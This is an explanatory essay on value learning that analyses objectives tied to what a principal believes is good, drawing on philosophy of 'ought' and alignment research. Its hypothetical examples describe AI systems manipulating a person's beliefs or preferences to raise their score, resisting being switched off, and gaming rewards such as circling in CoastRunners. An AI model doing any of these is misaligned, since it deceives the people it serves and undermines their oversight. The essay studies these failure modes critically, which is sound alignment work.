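# Value learning from what a principal believes is good, and the risk that the system changes those beliefs

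## Why a system might be told to pursue what someone believes is good

Value learning is an approach to designing artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system infers what to pursue from evidence about people, instead of working towards a goal its designers wrote down in advance. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. In most versions, the system's objective refers to a person or group, called the principal, and its success depends on what the principal wants or judges to be good. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates authority to an agent who acts on her behalf, as shareholders do to a manager. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this framework to AI and notes that a manager comes to the job with interests of his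 own, whereas an AI system has no values except the objective that people program into it. The choice of objective therefore matters a great deal.

### Goals that designers write down in advance

Designers usually state a goal to a machine as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or step a number. Take a program that plans Ana's free Saturdays. A simple reward function might be the score, from one to five, that Ana enters in the evening. A policy is a rule that determines what the program does in each situation. For example, it might propose a hill walk if the forecast is dry, but nothing before noon if Ana has slept badly. Nobody can know beforehand how a day will turn out, so the program compares policies by expected reward, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. If a hill walk scores five on a dry day and one on a wet day, and the chance of a dry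 day is 60 per cent, its expected reward is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is higher than that of a museum visit that always scores three.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the system uses trial and error to find a policy that earns a high total score over the long run. When the total covers a year of Saturdays, the assistant gets credit for anything it does this week that raises later scores, however it raises them.

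A reward function can miss what its designers meant. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a program trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a household robot with hungry children to feed and an empty refrigerator. The robot has information about the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat. An optimiser gives no weight to anything its goal leaves out, and a capable one will sacrifice it for a small gain in what the goal includes.

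Russell calls this way of building machines, with a fixed objective that the designers supply, the standard model. He grants that it worked well enough while machines had little scope. If the objective was wrong, someone switched the machine off, corrected the objective and tried again. A more capable machine that treats its objective as certain has reason to prevent this, since it cannot reach the goal while switched off. It also learns nothing about the goal from a shout of "stop", because it already takes the goal as known. LaCroix holds that it is impossible to specify an objective function completely and correctly. A weaker claim is enough for the argument, namely that designers usually cannot tell whether they have succeeded outside closed worlds such as chess.

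### Goals that the system has to find out

In value learning, a system works with several candidate reward functions, each with a probability, instead of a single known one. Suppose Ana's assistant has two candidates. There is a 60 per cent probability that she cares most about rest, in which case a day's reading in the garden is worth 10 to her and a concert 2. There is a 40 per cent probability that she cares most about music, in which case the reading is worth 0 and the concert 8. The expected value is 6 for reading and 4.4 for the concert, so an assistant that had to choose at once would pick reading. If it can ask Ana first, she answers truthfully, and the annoyance of being asked takes away one point, the expected value rises from 6 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 − 1 = 8.2.

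Uncertainty about the goal is useful only if the machine can learn more about it. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that uncertainty that no evidence could reduce does not affect what the machine does, because it can act on the average over the possible goals. When evidence is available, a machine that is unsure of the goal has a reason to ask people about it and to let them switch it off. If Ana reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the machine's plan was bad.

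Several proposals take this approach but differ in what the objective refers to. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gives an early formal version. Its agent has a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores whole histories of events, and it weights each function by its probability given everything the agent will have observed by the end. The objective therefore refers to whichever function the final evidence supports. The formula doesn't mention people, who come in only through the designers' choice of what counts as evidence for one function over another.

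The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a description of certain values and seals it in the envelope, and the machine's goal is to realise those values as far as it can. The goal stays fixed while the machine updates its estimate of what the goal requires as evidence arrives. In the formal version, the machine weights each candidate utility function by the probability that it meets a criterion set by the designers. The objective therefore refers to whatever meets the criterion, whether that is the writing in an envelope or the wishes of a living person. The formula makes these two cases look more alike than they are, because a person's wishes, unlike the writing, may change.

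Russell ties the objective to people from the start, in three principles for beneficial machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preference" very broadly, to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. If Ana could watch two films, each showing in full detail a future life she might lead, her preference would be which life she would rather have, or that she does not mind. Behaviour is only evidence of preferences, because people make mistakes. A chess player who loses, for example, did not want to lose. Russell means the current preferences of current people, not an ideal set or those of designers long dead. He avoids the word "values" because he does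 not want the machine to adopt anybody's ethics. He and his colleagues turned the principles into a mathematical game between a person and a machine, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

*Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, calls a system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Because the definition concerns the system's aim, an aligned system can still fail. If it believes its operator likes apples and buys them for her when she prefers oranges, Christiano counts it as aligned but mistaken. Russell's objective refers to the futures a person prefers, whereas Christiano's definition refers to what she wants the system to do, which may include restrictions on method. Ana may well want the assistant not to influence her tastes. How much this protects her depends on whether the assistant can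 change that wish too.

### Five targets that are easy to confuse

"What Ana wants" and "what Ana values" are loose expressions, and an objective that uses them could refer to any of five things. Suppose that the best thing Ana could do on Saturday is to visit her brother, with whom she has quarrelled. This is *what is good*. (Philosophers disagree about whether there are such facts; the example simply assumes one.)

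But Ana thinks the best use of the day is working extra hours, because she ranks diligence above peace in the family. This is her evaluative belief, or *what the principal believes is good*.

*What she wants* is to read in the garden, which she would choose if nobody were watching. *What she believes she wants* is a hill walk. She has thought of herself as a walker since her twenties, although she now turns back at the first café. *What she says or rates highly* is a museum followed by a concert. She gives it the top score when the assistant asks her to rate some draft plans, because it sounds like a cultivated person's day.

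An assistant would produce a different Saturday for each of the five targets. If the target is what is good, the assistant can't make the visit to her brother better or worse by changing Ana's opinions, except so far as those opinions are part of what makes the day good. With the other four targets, success depends on what is in Ana's mind or on what she says and does, and the assistant can affect her mind.

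Gabriel's is the best-known list of what an AI system might align with. Its six entries do not match the five one for one.

| Gabriel's target | What the system does | Nearest of the five | Ana's Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the principal tells it to do | What she says | A museum, because she typed "museum", even if it is shut |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by telling it | What she says, read for its sense | A museum that is open |
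| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | What she wants | The garden, where she has spent other free days |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | What she wants, after correction | Reading indoors, if she knew that rain was coming |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | The part of what is good that is good for her | Her brother, if making up would do her good |
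| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | What the principal, or her society, believes is good | Extra hours at work |

Gabriel moves down the list because each entry fails in some way. A system may take instructions too literally, and a person may intend something foolish or cruel. Behaviour is poor evidence of what people want, since a great many reward functions fit the same conduct. It is also an unreliable guide to what a system should do, because people want things that harm themselves or others. Gabriel adds a point from the economist Amartya Sen that people who have had little all their lives often come to want little. Such preferences are easy to satisfy, and they form without any machine's influence. Using informed preferences removes mistakes of fact, but someone has to decide which preferences to filter out, and a fully informed person can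 still have bad aims. Acting in a person's interest may also be wrong. Theft, for example, can benefit the thief.

Gabriel considers values last, and concedes that in practice AI would have to align with "some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself". Designers can't measure what is good directly. They have only people's judgements, including their own, so even a designer who cares only about what is good ends up with an objective that refers to what somebody believes is good. Gabriel also warns that those beliefs may be mistaken, and that a system cannot become ethical merely by studying what people already choose or think. He proposes looking for principles that people with different moral views could accept through a fair process. This changes whose beliefs count and how designers gather them, but the system's target is still what people believe.

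### The worry

Much current practice targets preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a common assumption that a system aligned with one person should act to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible. They object that it is unclear what alignment means once those preferences change.

Russell distinguishes between updating a preference and changing it, and the assistant might cause either. In an update, a person learns more about what she preferred all along, as when Ana goes to a concert and discovers how much music matters to her. In a change, her preferences become different without any new evidence about what they were. Russell's extreme examples of change are drugs and brain surgery.

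In the earlier example, asking Ana a question was worth 8.2. Now suppose the assistant can also fill her screen with praise of gardens all week, which lowers the total by half a point but makes her certain to value a day's reading at ten by Saturday. If the objective uses her preferences as they stand on Saturday (a shifting reading) rather than on Monday (a fixed reading), the campaign is worth 9.5, more than the question. The assistant would choose it even without ill will, provided it can run the campaign and its objective counts the result in its favor. If the objective referred to what Ana believes is good, the assistant could raise its total in the same way by changing her beliefs instead of her tastes.

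Russell's main real-world example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is to get clicks, and he argues that it does better by making users more predictable than by finding what they already like. In *Human Compatible*, he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says more cautiously that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. Because a click is something a user does, the example applies most directly to objectives tied to people's reactions, and only by analogy to those tied to their preferences and beliefs.

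Russell thinks a flat ban on changing anyone's preferences would not work, because the mere presence of a useful robot is likely to affect what people prefer. The later essay lists this among the open problems of his approach. In *If We Succeed*, he describes a machine that gradually moulds a person's preferences through small changes to her surroundings, and he compares this to the way propaganda shapes people to suit those who rule them. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that an intelligent machine might deliberately change people's preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy".

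## Ought-claims that are relative to someone's beliefs

If the assistant's objective refers to what Ana believes is good, it ought to fill her Saturday with extra hours at work. Her brother could agree with that and still think the extra hours are a bad idea, because this "ought" is relative to Ana's beliefs, not his. Such an ought-claim is indexed, meaning that it is true or false only relative to something the speaker names or the context supplies. Finlay and Snedegar, in *One Ought Too Many* (2014), compare "ought" on this view with "poisonous". Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, so nobody can answer "Is it poisonous?" without knowing to whom.

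The usual account of "ought" in linguistics comes from Angelika Kratzer. It starts with a set of possibilities and a ranking of them, and says that something ought to happen if it happens in all the top-ranked possibilities. The philosopher John Broome, in *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?* (2016), illustrates it with a customer who has just received a receipt from a cashier. The possibilities are all the ways things could go from there, ranked by the rules of politeness. The customer thanks the cashier in all the top-ranked possibilities, so she ought to thank the cashier.

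In *A problem about preference*, Gillies puts the standard and the information that an ought-claim depends on in brackets after the sentence: Homer ought to move his car (given the laws plus what we know). The laws are the standard, and what we know is the information. A complete claim also needs an agent and a time, because Homer is the one who has to move the car, and he can only do so now or later.

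### The standard

Almotahari and Rabern, in *The Onus in 'Ought'*, give two claims that apply different standards to the same choice. In view of the laws of the United States in the early 1960s, Muhammad Ali ought to fight in Vietnam, but in view of the Shariah, he ought to refrain. A speaker can truthfully make either claim, but can't truthfully say that Ali ought to fight and refrain, because a single "ought" takes only one standard.

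Several philosophers extend this treatment to morality as a whole. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that a moral "ought" makes sense only relative to an agreement among people about how to act. He later compared moral claims with claims about motion, which hold only relative to a frame of reference. James Dreier's *Internalism and Speaker Relativism* (1990) ties the standard to the speaker. What "good" expresses depends on what the speaker approves of, much as what "I" expresses depends on who is speaking. In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), Stephen Finlay argues that the standard is an end, such as winning a game or keeping the peace, and that an ought-claim concerns what best serves that end. On any of these views, Ana's evaluative beliefs could be a standard.

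Those beliefs would have to supply a ranking of possibilities, but people's opinions about what is good are patchy. Gillies shows how hard it is to build a ranking from them. Suppose you think it is better to go to the pub than not, but better to stay away on a Sunday. Today is Sunday, so clearly you ought to stay away. The usual method ranks one possibility above another if it satisfies every preference the other satisfies and at least one more. Going to the pub satisfies only the general preference, and staying away satisfies only the one about Sundays, so the method ranks neither above the other. A system that worked from a list of Ana's opinions would have the same problem, and its designers, not Ana, would have chosen the rule it used to fill the gaps.

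### The information

Frank Jackson's *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991) contains the best-known case. Jill, a doctor, is treating a man for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which.

Suppose relief is worth 8, a complete cure 10 and death −100. If B and C are each equally likely to cure or kill, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so Jill ought to give A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three drugs. Now suppose that B is in fact the cure, but Jill has misread an inconclusive chart and feels certain that the cure is C.

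| Information | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | What Jill ought to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 8 | 10 | −100 | B |
| Her evidence, read correctly | 8 | −45 | −45 | A |
| Her beliefs | 8 | −100 | 10 | C |

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), gives "wrong" and "ought" a separate sense for each row. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true. The evidence-relative sense is defined the same way, but with the beliefs that the available evidence gives us decisive reason to hold. If Jill gives C, she does what she ought to do only in the belief-relative sense, which is why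 we might call her careless but not cruel.

Some philosophers accept only the first row. G. E. Moore thought that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it will probably turn out best. This doesn't help Jill, because drug A certainly won't turn out best. A common response is to judge acts by their expected value instead, but Fred Feldman denies that this answers the charge that utilitarianism, which assesses acts by the welfare they produce, is impractical.

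*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a similar case, which goes back to Donald Regan and Parfit. Ten miners are underground, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, one miner drowns wherever the men are. When the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one leads to five expected deaths and blocking neither leads to one, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

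What a rescuer ought to do depends on how much she knows. If p is the probability that the miners are in A, blocking A leads to 10 × (1 − p) expected deaths, which is fewer than the one death from leaving both shafts open only when p exceeds 0.9. A rescuer who hears knocking and puts the probability at 80 per cent ought still to leave both shafts open, but at 95 per cent she ought to block A. She could not work out this threshold if she knew only that ten survivors are better than nine, and nine better than none. Kolodny and MacFarlane take from Allan Gibbard the point that choosing under uncertainty requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. An objective that refers to Ana's evaluative beliefs therefore needs the strength of her preferences as well as their order, and she may never have thought about their strength.

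Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." Kolodny and MacFarlane think she really does disagree with them. If "ought" always referred to the rescuers' own information, her advice would be false. If she and the rescuers were using the word in two different senses, they wouldn't be disagreeing. Two senses wouldn't be enough either. Suppose another adviser knows how the water will flow but not where the men are. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal A, and all the water will go into B. If they block B, all the water will go into A. If they block A, the sandbags will give way, the water will divide, and one man will drown wherever the miners are.

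Given her information, the rescuers ought to block A. Given all the facts, blocking A is never the best choice, since they should leave both shafts open if the men are in A and block B if the men are in B. Every new body of information could produce another verdict, and Jackson complained of an "annoying profusion of oughts". It is simpler to give "ought" one meaning that takes a body of information as an input.

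The case also contains a logical puzzle. Before any adviser turns up, the rescuers would accept that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and that they ought to block B if the miners are in B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which is false. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that "if" changes the information index. "If the miners are in A" adds the miners' location to what the rescuers know, and the "ought" is then about what would be best given that extra information. Since the rescuers don't have that information, the two conditionals don't establish what they ought to do now.

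This answer requires giving up modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer q from "if p, then q" and p. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) also gives up the rule, but indexes "ought" to a partition, a way of dividing up the possibilities that the context makes salient. Carr argues in *The If P, Ought P Problem* that information plays two separate roles in these claims and that Kolodny and MacFarlane wrongly make them vary together. Whichever account is right, an assistant that doesn't know whether Ana cares more about rest or music is in the same position as the rescuers, and may do better to ask her than to plan for either.

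The Philosophers' Magazine doubts that an index for information makes sense. Its example is what a woman ought to do, given only that she made a promise. We cannot conceive of a world that contains only that fact, and in any fuller world she promised either freely or under duress, which affects what she ought to do. This is a good objection to reading "given only" as a description of a world with nothing else in it. On Kratzer's account, however, the information picks out every complete world that it leaves open, including some where the woman promised freely and others where someone forced her, and a verdict has to take all of them into account. The rescuers reason this way about the two shafts.

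### The agent and the time

Finlay and Snedegar contrast "Larry ought to win the lottery" with "Vince ought to stop driving drunk". The first means that it would be best if Larry won, which doesn't imply that anybody should rig the draw or even that Larry should buy a ticket. The second means that stopping is Vince's responsibility. He can do it and will be to blame if he doesn't. Ralph Wedgwood, in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), marks the difference by attaching an agent and a time to the "ought" itself. The time matters because knowledge and options change. If a laboratory identifies the cure at noon, Jill ought to give drug A at eleven and drug B at one.

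Almotahari and Rabern test whether ought-claims can be explained by ranking outcomes alone, without reference to an agent. They use a principle from ancient Greek ethics, that one ought to be wronged by another person rather than wrong them. On this principle, Ann ought to let Betty wrong her rather than wrong Betty, and Betty ought to let Ann wrong her rather than wrong Ann. For a single ranking to make both claims true, each outcome would have to rank above the other, which is impossible. Yet the principle is coherent, whether or not it is right. Lee, in *On the Agent-Relativity of ‘Ought’*, solves the problem by letting the ranking vary from agent to agent, so that Ann's obligations determine the ranking for Ann and Betty's determine the ranking for Betty.

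Suppose Ana believes it is wrong to manipulate people. If the assistant uses that belief to rank outcomes, with less manipulation always better, then it ought to manipulate one person whenever this would stop two others from manipulating people. If it treats the belief as a rule about what each agent may do, it ought not to manipulate anyone. Ana's words fit both readings, but the first would probably horrify her.

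### The alignment objective in this notation

With the indices in place, the objective can have an exact form. Write V for the standard, a function that gives each outcome w the value it has according to Ana's evaluative beliefs. Write E for the assistant's own evidence, and Pr(w | x, E) for the probability of outcome w on that evidence if the assistant does x. Then the assistant ought at time t, relative to V and E, to do whichever act x open to it at t has the largest value of

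Σ Pr(w | x, E) × V(w),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes w. This is the expected reward of the previous section, with Ana's evaluative beliefs as the reward function.

Suppose Ana thinks a Saturday's work is worth 10 at the office and 7 at home. She is sure that the office will be open. The assistant has seen a notice that makes it 70 per cent likely that the office will be shut, and a wasted journey is worth nothing to her. Her brother thinks the visit is worth 10 and a day of her work is worth at most 2, wherever she does it.

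| Standard | Information | What the assistant ought to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's evaluative beliefs | Ana's | The office (10 against 7) |
| Ana's evaluative beliefs | The assistant's | Work at home (7 against 0.3 × 10 = 3) |
| Her brother's evaluative beliefs | The assistant's | The visit (10 against 2 at most) |

The objective corresponds to the middle row, which uses Ana's view of what is worth doing but corrects for her mistakes about the building. In practice the assistant is also unsure of V, so it averages over the candidates for V as before.

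The middle row is a belief-relative ought, but it differs from Parfit's. His sense concerns the agent's own beliefs, so when Jill reaches for drug C, we look at what she believed. Here the agent is the assistant, but the beliefs are Ana's. They are part of the world in which the assistant acts, like the weather, except that the assistant talks to Ana every day and may be able to change what she believes.

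Parfit's sense also concerns beliefs about facts. If the laboratory finds that C kills, Jill will take back her claim that she ought to give it. The objective instead uses Ana's beliefs about what is good, and no discovery about the office can show that diligence matters less than she thinks. It is hard to apply Parfit's formula to these beliefs by asking what the assistant ought to do if they were true. Many philosophers hold that basic moral truths could not have been different. On that view, if Ana's basic moral beliefs are false, they could not have been true, and it is hard to say what would follow if they were. Using her beliefs as a ranking avoids this difficulty, because the assistant can apply a ranking whether or not it is correct.

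Parfit also has a fourth, moral-belief-relative sense, in which an act is wrong if the agent believes that it is wrong in the ordinary sense. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of someone who believes that one ought never to be kind to anybody under eleven. For him, comforting a lost child would be wrong in this sense. The objective resembles this sense more than the other three, but it uses the principal's beliefs instead of the agent's, and it applies them to acts that the principal may never have considered. For example, Ana has no opinion about working at home this Saturday because she thinks the office will be open.

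What the assistant ought to do now depends on V. Gillies notes that an "ought" can change with the normative constraints as well as with what we know. If you want to become mayor, and only those who go to the pub become mayor, you ought to go to the pub. If you then acquire an equally unconditional preference for staying away, it is no longer the case that you ought to go, although you have learnt nothing new about elections. Similarly, if V is read as shifting with Ana's evaluative beliefs, a change in those beliefs changes what the assistant ought to do. The formula doesn't settle whether to read V this way, a question that philosophers of language discuss under the headings of scope and rigid reference.

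### Whether a relative ought binds anyone

Someone who says that the assistant ought, relative to Ana's beliefs, to plan a day's work is reporting a fact about Ana and some facts about offices. They don't have to think the work would be good, and her brother could say the same thing with regret. If Ana wakes up on Friday believing that peace in the family matters most, the claim becomes false, even though the work and the quarrel haven't changed.

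A relative ought-claim doesn't give anyone a reason to act, either. Broome observes that we have no reason to conform to the well-known grammatical rule that one ought not to end a sentence with a preposition. His principle of Enkrasia provides a stricter test. It says rationality requires that if a person believes at some time that she herself ought to do something, and that it is up to her whether she does it, then she intends at that time to do it. The principle fails if we replace "ought" with "ought, relative to Victorian etiquette", because a woman who believes that Victorian etiquette requires her to wear gloves, but doesn't intend to wear any, is perfectly rational.

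Broome's own example is a conversation at a cheese-tasting. One person tells another that she ought to try a certain cheese because she would love it. When she asks whether she really ought to, he replies that as far as her health is concerned she ought not. She already knew both things and is asking whether she ought to try it, taking both into account. Broome thinks this question makes sense, and that only a belief about this final "ought" gives her something she can rationally act on. Sometimes the question has no answer, and then she may do either. Broome recommends keeping "ought" for this use and saying "requires" elsewhere. The assistant's designers would then say that Ana's beliefs require extra hours at work, which nobody would mistake for advice.

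Contextualists, who hold that the context of use supplies the index, can reply that Broome is asking for something that does not exist. For Harman, every moral "ought" is relative, as all motion is, but people who accept the standard can still be motivated by it. When Ana says that the assistant ought to plan a day's work, she speaks from her own standard and commits herself. On Finlay's view, a speaker can leave the end unstated because she takes her hearers to share it. Contextualism explains a good deal about how people use "ought", but it also implies that an ought-claim has no force for those who don't share the standard. Harman accepted this. He imagined beings from outer space with no concern at all for human life, and thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to harm us.

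Contextualism has trouble explaining disagreement, as the case of the rescuers' adviser showed. If Ana means "relative to my standard" and her brother means "relative to mine", then "It ought to plan a day's work" and "No, it ought to plan the visit" are both true and do not conflict. John MacFarlane's relativism is meant to fix this. On his view, they are disputing a single claim whose truth depends on the assessor's position, so Ana is right to call it true and her brother is right to call it false. This explains why her brother can say "No", but it doesn't help anyone decide whose beliefs to build into the assistant. And if the speaker adds "relative to Ana's beliefs", the claim is true for every assessor, including those who think it is no guide to what to do.

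Broome does not need to prove Kratzer's account wrong. He allows that his final "ought" might be one more case of it, with a ranking that takes everything into account. That "ought" would still be the only one it is rational to act on. Kratzer's account of the word's meaning would not determine which ranking to use for it, so people would still have to argue about that.

Broome also thinks that the usual semantics implies too much, because on that semantics whatever is true in all the top-ranked possibilities ought to be so. Repaying your debts requires that no asteroid destroys the Earth, but it doesn't follow that you ought to stop asteroids. Similarly, if in all the top-ranked outcomes Ana believes that gardens are good, the usual semantics implies that she ought to believe it. This doesn't follow on Broome's alternative, which lists the things that a person ought to do. But rejecting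 the inference doesn't protect Ana, because the assistant will try to change her mind if doing so produces a larger total, whether or not she ought to have the new belief.

For the same reason, a claim without authority can still govern what a machine does. The designers are the ones who need a reason to use Ana's beliefs as the standard, and two are obvious. It is her Saturday, so she should decide how to spend it. She also knows her own life better than they do, so her opinion is evidence of what would be good for her. Both reasons are much weaker for a belief that the assistant has instilled in her. If the assistant praises gardens for a week and she comes to rank them first, then relative to her beliefs it ought to plan a day in the garden. But her new opinion is mainly evidence of what the assistant showed her, and a designer who defers to it is largely deferring to the assistant.

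## Which of the principal's beliefs the objective refers to

Designers who tell an assistant to pursue what Ana believes is good also have to decide at what time her beliefs count. Suppose that on Monday she ranks extra hours at work first, but by Saturday, after a week of hearing gardens praised, she ranks a day in the garden first. The assistant could act on either ranking and still follow the instruction.

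On the *fixed reading*, the objective refers to what the principal believes at one set time, whatever she comes to believe later. On the *shifting reading*, it refers to whatever she believes when someone comes to judge the outcome, so it changes as she changes. Write V(w; b) for the value of outcome w according to a set of beliefs b. Let b₀ be the beliefs she holds at the set time, and b(w) the beliefs she holds at the end of outcome w. The assistant then picks the act x with the largest value of

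Σ Pr(w | x, E) × V(w; b₀) on the fixed reading, or

Σ Pr(w | x, E) × V(w; b(w)) on the shifting reading,

where E is the assistant's evidence, as before. An outcome includes what people think in it, so on the shifting reading each outcome supplies the standard for its own score. If the principal's beliefs stay the same in every outcome, the two formulas agree about every act. Designers could therefore test an assistant for months on people whose opinions it can't affect, and never find out which objective they had built.

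### References that move and references that stay put

In lectures at Princeton in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke called an expression a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. Suppose Ada is the mayor of a small town. The name "Ada" is rigid, but "the mayor" isn't, because it would have referred to her opponent if he had won the election. "What Ada believes is good" isn't rigid either, because it refers to a different ranking in an outcome where she has changed her mind. "What Ada actually believes on 1 March" refers to the same ranking in every outcome, including those where she later changes her mind.

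Ada's state of mind on 1 March still determines which ranking the rigid phrase refers to. But the ranking itself is about buildings and roads, and changing her mind in April can't raise any building's place in it.

A related distinction is between desires that are *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Suppose Tom wants to marry the richest woman in town. If his desire is de re, he wants to marry a particular woman, Joan, who happens to be the richest, and he would still want to marry her if she lost her money. If his desire is de dicto, he wants to marry whoever is the richest. He can then succeed by marrying Joan, or by bankrupting Joan and marrying Carol, the second richest. On the shifting reading, the assistant's goal is de dicto. The assistant succeeds if Ada gets what she believes is good, and it can work towards that by changing the town or by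 changing what she believes.

The assistant can't have a de re goal of building a museum, because it may not know yet that Ada favours one. Its goal needs a description that lets it investigate what the description refers to but not change it. Bostrom gives an example in *Superintelligence* of values written inside a sealed envelope, which stay the same whatever the machine comes to think they are.

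*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares three instructions about such an envelope, and each has a counterpart for Ada.

| The agent should maximise the reward that | Counterpart for Ada | If the agent writes its own letter |
|---|---|---|
| someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago | What Ada believed on 1 March | The original letter still defines the goal |
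| someone will write in the envelope in an hour's time | Whatever Ada believes at the end | The agent has chosen its own goal |
| someone would have written there in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on | What Ada would have come to believe without the assistant | It learns nothing about the letter that would have been there |

They call the instruction about the future letter highly riggable, meaning the agent can steer what it learns. The instruction about the letter that someone would have written avoids this problem if the agent obeys it properly. It also lets Ada's beliefs develop after 1 March, as long as the assistant doesn't cause the change.

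### Whether new attitudes would make new things valuable

Philosophers who explain value by people's attitudes face a similar question about value itself. In Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989, reprinted 1999), a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that, for Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, the ideal conditions involve being imaginatively acquainted with it, and "we" may refer only to the speaker if other people's dispositions differ.

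Suppose a drug in the water left everyone disposed, under those conditions, to value car parks above museums. Would car parks then be more valuable? Lewis writes that his theory does "not quite" imply that different dispositions would have made different things values, but he admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

One way to arrive at "not quite" is to make the definition rigid, so that a value is whatever we are disposed to value as we actually are. Museums then remain more valuable in the drugged world. But the drugged people can use the same definition, and when they do, "as we actually are" refers to their dispositions. They would be as justified in calling car parks valuable as we are in denying it. The rigid definition lets us judge their world by our standard, but gives us no reason to prefer our standard to theirs. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012)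 describes a similar danger that, when people's dispositions differ, nothing is valuable as such, only valuable for me or valuable for you. The same could happen to one person over time, with one set of values for Ada in March and another for Ada in June.

This is a serious problem for a theory of value, but a smaller one for a designer, who only needs the objective to refer to something the assistant can't change. She doesn't have to show that Ada's beliefs in March are the correct ones.

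The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the shifting reading in a blog post, *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). He imagines programmers who try to give an AI the principle "Do what I want" and end up with a utility function that scores combinations of what the programmer desires and what exists. Twenty units of X score 20 if the programmer weakly desires X, and thirty units of Y score 60 if the programmer strongly desires Y. Either good scores 0 if the programmer desires the other. If X is hard to obtain and Y is as plentiful as iron atoms, the AI will alter the programmer to want Y and then produce a lot of it.

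Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one computes 2 + 3. The other computes the answer to the question "What does this calculator output when you press those keys?", so any output is correct. He thinks people are like the first calculator. A person deciding what she should do asks what will keep her friends from harm, and doesn't assume that whatever she decides will be right. If people judged the future only by whether it contained both a desire and the thing desired, they would welcome an operation that made them strongly want something easy to provide.

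One reader of the post doubted this, because people take up ascetic philosophies to want less, and few would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that such people change only their instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else. That reply is convincing for the pill, because someone who takes it already wants both health and pleasure. An ascetic changes more than her instrumental values, but she does so because she already thinks a simple life is better. The fixed reading can allow for both cases, since a person's earlier standard may favour a change in what she wants. A third reader suggested repairing the AI by holding the programmer's desire constant and letting the score vary only with the quantity of goods, which amounts to the fixed reading.

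### The argument for manipulation

The worry about value learning can now take the form of an argument with five premises:

1. The system ranks actions by how well their results fit the principal's evaluative beliefs.
2. The beliefs that count are those she holds at the time of judging the outcome.
3. The system can change those beliefs and can predict the change.
4. Some belief that it can bring her to hold is easier to satisfy than the one she holds now.
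5. Nothing else in the objective counts against the change.

It follows that the system does better by changing her beliefs than by leaving them alone.

Suppose Ada's town owns an empty plot and she has put an assistant in charge of developing it. By her present beliefs a museum scores 4 and a car park 0. The assistant can persuade her, at a cost of 1, to adopt beliefs on which the car park scores 9 and the museum 0. It has four possible plans:

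| Plan | Fixed reading | Shifting reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Ada's beliefs alone, build the museum | 4 | 4 |
| Leave Ada's beliefs alone, build the car park | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade Ada, build the museum | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Persuade Ada, build the car park | 0 − 1 = −1 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

Under the shifting reading, the assistant persuades her and builds the car park, which scores 8 instead of 4. Under the fixed reading, it builds the museum and doesn't spend resources persuading her. The scores are the same whether the assistant persuades her with lies or with accurate reports about parking.

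The assistant might aim at what is good and treat Ada's beliefs as evidence about that, rather than rank actions by how well they fit her beliefs. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with an owner who keeps calling some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner rewarded when he says the word gains by tricking him into saying it more. A value learner that treats the word as evidence of something else gains nothing from the trick, because it only makes the evidence less reliable.

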